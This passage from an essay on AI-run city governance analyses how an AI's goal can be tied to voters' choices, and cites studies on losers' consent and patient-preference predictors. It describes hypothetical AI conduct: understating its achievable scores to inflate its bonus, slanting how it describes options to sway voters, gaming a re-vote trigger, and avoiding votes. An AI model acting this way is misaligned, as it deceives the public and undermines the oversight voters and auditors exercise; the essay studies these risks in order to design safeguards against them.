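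The bonus has to match the scores that the AI can reach. If cheaper steel lets a rail plan score 70, rail becomes worth 100 with the bonus, and shifting the vote by ten points towards rail gains one point. In the first example of the road and rail mandates, persuading voters lowered every plan's score by two points, so the AI would now do better to leave them alone. Armstrong and colleagues ask whether there could be compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify, and this might be one.

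The AI shouldn't supply the figures for the bonus, though. If it claimed it could score only 50 on rail, its bonus would be ten points too large and it would gain if rail won. An AI that doesn't care how the vote goes also has no reason to protect the vote from interference by others, or to avoid swaying it by accident.

The city could also fix the goal for a limited term. One election sets the AI's goal, the AI is scored only on what happens before the next election, and that election sets the goal for its successor. Voters can then change course every four years, and the AI gains nothing by influencing what they choose next. But an AI scored over four years will choose bus lanes over a railway that takes ten years to build. If its score includes the finished railway, it has a reason to make sure that voters choose the same goal again.

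People accept that mayors spend their terms influencing the voters who will decide whether to re-elect them. But an AI could influence a vote about itself more than a mayor can, because it might answer most of the voters' questions about the alternatives.

### Winning the vote and losing the decision

If the AI follows the imagined vote, 60% of voters get the plan they voted against. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when it goes against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this willingness.

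The researchers asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, one of which would raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had already spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of the interviewed participants, and about half of the others, used a display that placed interviewees on a scale of predicted support for each proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had chosen which interviewees to display so that the majority appeared to support that result.

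Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this estimate is much less certain (p = 0.06). The interview reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving an effect of about 0.18 for people who had both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. The comparison is imperfect because the interviewed participants had come back for a second session, while the others were new recruits.

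The results are encouraging for a city that wants people to accept a real defeat. But the display made participants trust a majority that the researchers had constructed, so an equally good display might make people trust a false account of an imagined vote. The participants also believed they had lost to other people. In the city, the supporters of rail would lose despite having won the actual vote, and Fulay and colleagues didn't test how people react to that.

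Interviews with some participants suggest that an explanation might not be enough. One said that majority support was "not a reason" for a policy. Another said they had to respect the decision but could still protest and write letters. Some wanted to vote again after hearing other people's experiences. The system has no way to repeal or reform a decision, which the researchers list as one of its limits.

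### A trigger, an audit or a guide

The city could also use the counterfactual without letting it overrule a vote. For example, it could hold a second vote if removing the AI's influence would reverse the result. In the referendum, removing that influence turns a 20-point lead for rail into a four-point lead for roads, so residents would vote again after an independent body had explained what the AI told people and which of its claims were wrong.

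In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign. The court didn't try to work out who would have won without the campaign and make that person president. The country held the election again in May 2025.

A trigger can give the AI a new reason to cheat if its goal follows the final vote and it makes the estimate itself. Suppose every vote is an even contest, and the AI claims it had a large influence whenever rail wins. Roads wins half of the first votes and half of the second votes held after a rail win, so it wins 75% of the time overall. With the original scores, this raises the AI's expected score from 75 to 82.5. The city can prevent this by having someone else make the estimate and apply the same test whichever side wins.

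The city could also use the counterfactual decision to audit the AI's influence. It would build the railway, as the residents decided, and publish a report on how the AI affected them. The report might find that, of the twelve voters who changed sides, seven did so because the AI corrected an old cost estimate and five because it described car journeys by their cost and train journeys by their comfort. If those five had not switched, rail would still have won by 55 to 45. Residents may be glad of the correction but want the slanted descriptions to stop before the next vote. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with deliberative polls is one model for such an audit, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests that social choice theory could supply formal measures for others.

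An audit can also detect patterns that a single vote can't reveal. If the AI's influence were equally likely to favour the easier or the harder goal, the chance of it favouring the easier one in at least nine of ten votes would be only about 1%. An error in one estimate also does less damage in an audit, because the city doesn't build anything based on that estimate. However, an AI that did sway the vote keeps what it gained, so an audit deters this only if the city acts on the findings, perhaps by replacing the AI.

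The last use is as a guide where nobody has voted. On the night of the flood, the AI might estimate that the assembly would want the night buses to reach the hospital first. Revel and Pénigaud say that a representation of the collective will should work like a compass, helping people find their way without prescribing a route. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions and see a better role for them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold their leaders to account. On either view, a duty officer should decide about the buses, with the AI's estimate as advice.

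People who have made decisions for patients seem to want a similar arrangement. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that would predict what a patient wants. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care.

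If the AI or the mayor can rely on an estimate whenever there is no vote, each has a reason to avoid holding votes. The city can limit this by having any decision based on an estimate expire at the assembly's next meeting unless the members confirm it. It should also allow only actions that are easy to undo, such as rerouting buses for a night. This would rule out demolishing houses for a ring road, since a later vote couldn't restore them.
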